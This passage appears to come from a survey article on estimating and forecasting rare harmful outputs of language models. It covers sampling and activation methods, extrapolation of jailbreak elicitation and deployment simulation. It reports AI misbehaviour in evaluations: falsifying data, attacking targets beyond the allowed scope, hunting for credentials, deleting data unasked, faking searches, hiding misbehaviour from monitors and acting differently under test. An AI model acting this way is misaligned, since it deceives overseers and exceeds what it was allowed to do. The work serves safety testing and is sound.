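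The comparison may also put importance sampling at an unfair disadvantage. For disinformation, only 2.34% of the samples from the proposal were harmful, slightly fewer than from Llama itself, and a proposal can't save samples unless it makes the behavior more common. On the story-writing model, the proposal produced toxic text in 45% of samples, but the weights were so uneven that importance sampling was only about 0.6 times as efficient as counting. The reported saving of 10 to 20 times therefore may not hold for other models and behaviors.

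The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of the behavior changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues estimated how often the story model passed a strict toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples for lower thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was about 2.9 in 10,000. The importance sampler's estimate was 58% too low because its proposal favored the most toxic stories and rarely produced milder ones. The better versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the true rate.

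### Estimating rare outputs from internal activations

Other methods use a model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton introduced some of them in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which studies how often prompts produce a particular next token. They tested models with one, two and four layers on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times per estimate, and they checked the estimates against results from about 4.3 billion random prompts.

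Two of the methods were importance samplers that searched for prompts leading to the token. These methods can fail if such prompts are hard to find. For example, a model could in principle compute a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Finding a prompt that produces a particular output would then be practically impossible, even though the output's probability would be easy to estimate.

The paper's main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), estimates how often a model would produce a rare token without needing to find a prompt that triggers it. QLD splits each activation vector from the end of the network into two parts and assumes the parts vary independently. Any first part can then be paired with any second part, so 65,536 real activations give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token.

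Wu and Hilton found in 2024 that the importance samplers did better than QLD, but before scoring, they had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the raw estimates with a different measure and fixed an error in the published QLD code. QLD then did better on average than both importance samplers at every model size. For the rarest tokens, the importance samplers often found no suitable prompt and returned exactly zero. QLD's estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens, probably because the two parts of an activation aren't really independent.

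Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the rare event occurs when the score reaches zero. In each round, the software starts with 2,000 activations and keeps the 40% with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, then makes many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would lower its score below the lowest score kept. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds.

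These estimates were less biased than QLD's, but errors for individual tokens varied more. Depending on the model and type of prompt, the standard deviation of the errors ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of more than 1,000. Some of the worst estimates, for prompts made of random hexadecimal characters, were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced these to a mismatch between the tails of the real distribution of ordinary activations and those of the distribution they had assumed.

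Running the method again wouldn't reveal such errors, because repeated estimates for the same token typically agreed to within about 25%. GA-AMLS can also reach activations that no real prompt would produce. It takes about 400 seconds per estimate on the two-layer model, compared with just over one second for QLD.

GA-AMLS generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while QLD did better when underestimates counted much more. A developer looking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD's high estimates. But the tests give little support for either choice on current models, because the largest model tested had four layers, while Llama-3.1-8B has 32, and the tests covered only single tokens, not whole answers.

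### Models available only through an interface

Outside testers often can't see a commercial model's activations or token probabilities. RareTrap, the method that Eshra and colleagues used for extremely long and repetitive responses, requires only sending prompts and reading the responses.

The software uses splitting across prompts. It builds each prompt from the vocabulary of a small public model, using a list of 200 random numbers. It sends 1,000 prompts to the tested model and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It then makes small changes to their numbers to get 900 new prompts, keeping a change only if the response is still long enough, and repeats the process with a higher length threshold.

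With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, 2,243 and then 6,000. Each of the first three steps has a probability of one in ten, and 23.3% of the samples in the last round passed 6,000. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of about 1 in 4,300 for responses that long. The process took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of independent prompts would have had a 42% chance of producing no such response. At high reasoning effort, the estimate for responses of at least 20,000 tokens was about 1 in 3,000.

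For GPT-5.4 at its highest tested effort, the estimate for 20,000 tokens was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts. Splitting wasn't really necessary here, because 1,900 independent prompts would have produced about 25 such responses.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with counting for four combinations of open model and behavior. In all four, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from counting. They make no claim about RareTrap's accuracy for rates too low to check by counting, and they didn't check its estimates for the two commercial models.

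The prompts are also unlike anything most users would write. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and using a different public model to build the prompts changed some estimates for open models by up to a factor of 100. RareTrap's estimates are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same artificial prompts.

Length also suits splitting unusually well because it varies in small steps. A judge that scores every refusal as zero provides no such steps, so if all 1,000 initial responses are refusals, the software can't identify which prompts came closest to a harmful answer.

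## Can tests predict rare behavior at the scale of deployment?

A developer can measure a rare behavior well on a fixed set of prompts and still not know how often it will appear after release. Deployment brings far more prompts than any test, and they may be of different kinds.

Take a behavior with a one-in-a-million chance per use, in a model that people use a million times a day. On average, it will appear once a day. The chance of at least one case on any given day is

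$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 63\%$$

because some days have no cases and others have several. Over a week, the chance is 99.9%. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of showing the behavior. Forecasting methods need far fewer samples than the three million that counting would take, because they extrapolate from how close the model comes to misbehaving on the worst test prompts.

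### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

In an ordinary test, a prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 almost always counts as a pass. Jones and colleagues use the remaining 1 in 10,000. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Take a sample of test prompts and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each one.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. A probability can't exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores never predicts an impossible probability.
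3. Keep the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest is roughly a one-in-1,000 score and the tenth highest a one-in-100 score.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

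The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of $S$ falls in a straight line.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\log p$ by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is 1.5:

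| Prompts | Probability for the worst prompt | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

No test prompt produced the behavior more than once in 10,000 samples, but the forecast is that a million prompts would include one that produces it about once in 15 samples. The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which a tester has to estimate from ten points. If the true factor were 1.2, the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce the behavior only 0.17% of the time, a tenth of the forecast rate.

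The same line also gives forecasts for the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, and for the chance of seeing the behavior at least once if each prompt gets one answer.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with results from larger sets. They also tried a simpler baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. This assumes that $-\log p$ has a log-normal distribution.

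| Forecast | Average error, straight line | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one case (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, the straight-line forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. 72% of them were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02.

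The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The baseline relies mostly on ordinary prompts, which may reveal little about the worst ones.

Most of these tests didn't measure harmful answers directly. Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins:

- The probability of one exact harmful text, which is cheap to compute but leaves out every other wording.
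- The probability of one informative keyword at its place in that text. This is just as cheap, but it describes an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.
- The share of sampled answers that contain the keyword anywhere. This is closest to actual harm and by far the most expensive, though an answer could contain the word without being useful.

They tried the third stand-in on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 or 500 samples per prompt. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

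Jones and colleagues also ran an experiment without hostile requests. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test instructions had pushed the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%, the worst-case forecast was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller in this experiment, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does in open-ended work.

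None of the larger sets was more than a thousand times the size of the test set. Predicting behavior across a billion uses from 1,000 test prompts means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked whether it does.

### New wordings and unseen prompts

The worst prompt in a test may depend on how the tester happened to phrase it. The table gives more results from the earlier rewording experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. It compares the estimated chance of a harmful answer to two of the original requests with the chance for the most harmful rewording of each:

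| Model | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion → 0.15% | 1 in a million → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million → 0.14% | 1 in 8 million → 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 → 14% | 1 in 5,000 → 45% |

Counting can't confirm the smallest estimates, but a tester who tried only the original wordings would have greatly underestimated the risk from people who ask the same thing with different wording.

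Many prompts together can be more informative than any one of them. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$. If deployment prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

If one test prompt in 500 has a probability above 50% of producing the behavior, there is an 86% chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one like it. If no test prompt exceeds 50%, a forecast based only on the observed share will be zero, so the tester needs to fit the tail of the distribution, as Jones and colleagues do.

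Angell and colleagues tested this on all 7,725 rewordings. They put a random 30% in the test set and treated the rest as deployment. The forecasts matched the results well. They also used estimated probabilities of harmful answers, a more realistic measure than the probability of one fixed text.

However, this was a fairly easy test. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the test set almost certainly included some version of every request. Each request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all of them ended up in the deployment set was only about 1 in 7,500. The result supports predictions about new wordings of familiar requests, but a test of new requests would have to hold out all 25 versions of a request together.

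### When the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt

The forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. But a forecast can fail even when the test and deployment prompts are random samples from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum give an example in which 0.32% of prompts are a much more effective kind of attack. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test set contains none, the line fitted to its scores describes only the ordinary prompts, and the worst deployment prompt can be far above it. If the scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about the rare kind, no method can fix this using the test scores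 alone.

They found a similar failure with real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst deployment prompt was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050 prompts, even though this was only an eightfold extrapolation.

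Their analysis identifies two other sources of error. Chance variation among the top test scores affects every forecast, even when the true tail is straight, and usually makes the forecast too high. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low, depending on which way it curves. So a developer who sees ten points close to a line can't be sure that the line continues.

### Training a model so that the forecast works

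Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, their software repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. It fits the line to the small set, measures how far the large set's highest scores are from it, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared error.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. This happened in a trial without safeguards, where the forecasts' squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore blocks the part of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score.

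They tested the method in two settings. In a password game, users try to get a language model to reveal a secret word. In a grid world, an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new sets of prompts or layouts:

| Method | Password game | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
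| Training for accurate forecasts | 60 | 14 |
| Training only to reduce risk or raise reward | Under 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecasts, same model | Under 6 | 6 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, plus correction | 75 | 52 |
| Training on risk or reward, plus correction | Under 6 | 26 |

A sixtyfold drop in squared error is about an eightfold drop in the error itself. In the grid world, the new method beat ordinary training only after the forecasts were also corrected.

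The training also lowered the probability that the password was the first word of the reply, which was the measure of safety it used. A model could lower this probability by revealing the password later in the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none. By the usual calculation, the trained version's true leak rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700.

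The largest model trained in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of scored prompts for training, including the rare kinds. It may help a developer who makes many forecasts for similar tasks, but the experiments don't show that it works for a kind of attack absent from the training data.

### When the model changes after the forecast

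A line fitted to one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried a gentler version of their training, designed to change the model as little as possible. In the password game, the KL divergence from the original model, measured at the first word of replies to ordinary prompts, was only 0.00046 nats. Yet the highest probability of a leak fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 400.

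That change was an improvement because the training aimed for one, but it still shows that a small divergence can hide a large change in the worst cases. A developer who fine-tunes a model after making a forecast should measure the elicitation probabilities again.

Rerunning the old test prompts may not reveal a change in rare behavior. After the fine-tuning on poisoned fish recipes described earlier, GPT-4o was more likely to misbehave when a question mentioned the sea. Someone writing a test set before that training would have had no reason to include such questions, so the test set's ten highest scores might have stayed the same.

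### Does past traffic predict future behavior?

Developers can make test prompts more realistic by taking them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes everything after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A language model then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

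Researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior by GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7.

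The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test software and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. They remained even when the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own deployment. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This result is encouraging for ordinary use over a few months, but it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or new features that change what people ask for.

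Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model gave a better forecast than simulation did for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. But simulation did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Realistic prompts also help because models may behave differently when they recognize a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled about 5% of both real and simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

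Simulation can still miss behavior that is too rare for the sample size. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a similar test with about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A behavior had to occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

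### What a developer's published rate can establish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of rare misbehavior along with the number of tasks tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had two models redo the last turn of each, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor rated the severity of each result from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means the model did something that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means the action was part of a broader misaligned plan.

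| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or above | 34 | 73 |
| Rate | 0.063% (1 in 1,600) | 0.135% (1 in 740) |
| 95% interval, calculated from the counts | 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 950 to 1 in 590 |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |

On these tasks, the monitor flagged Astra about half as often, and the difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. If Astra did a million similar tasks a day, the measured rate would mean about 630 severe flags.

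The zeros are much less informative. With no flags in 54,218 tasks, the true rate of severity 4 flags could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 55 a day at the same volume. The test therefore can't show that such behavior is as rare as one in a million.

The interval also accounts only for chance, not for errors by the monitor, which relied on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehavior there. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's bad actions than of Sol's, the real improvement would be smaller than the table shows. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The improvement remained after excluding tasks where either model showed such signs, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

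The overall rate also hides some changes. Flags at severity 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common. Each model had only one attempt at each task, so the 34 flags can't show whether a few tasks reliably trigger misbehavior, as in the earlier model A, or many tasks each carry a small risk, as in model B. Repeating each flagged task 100 times would help distinguish these cases and take only 3,400 runs. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers give the model different work.

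The same document also includes reports of rare behavior from two outside groups. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo cautioned that low rates like this are weak evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often suspected it was being tested and the testing period was short.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. A forecast for real use would therefore depend on how often customers write the clearer instructions.
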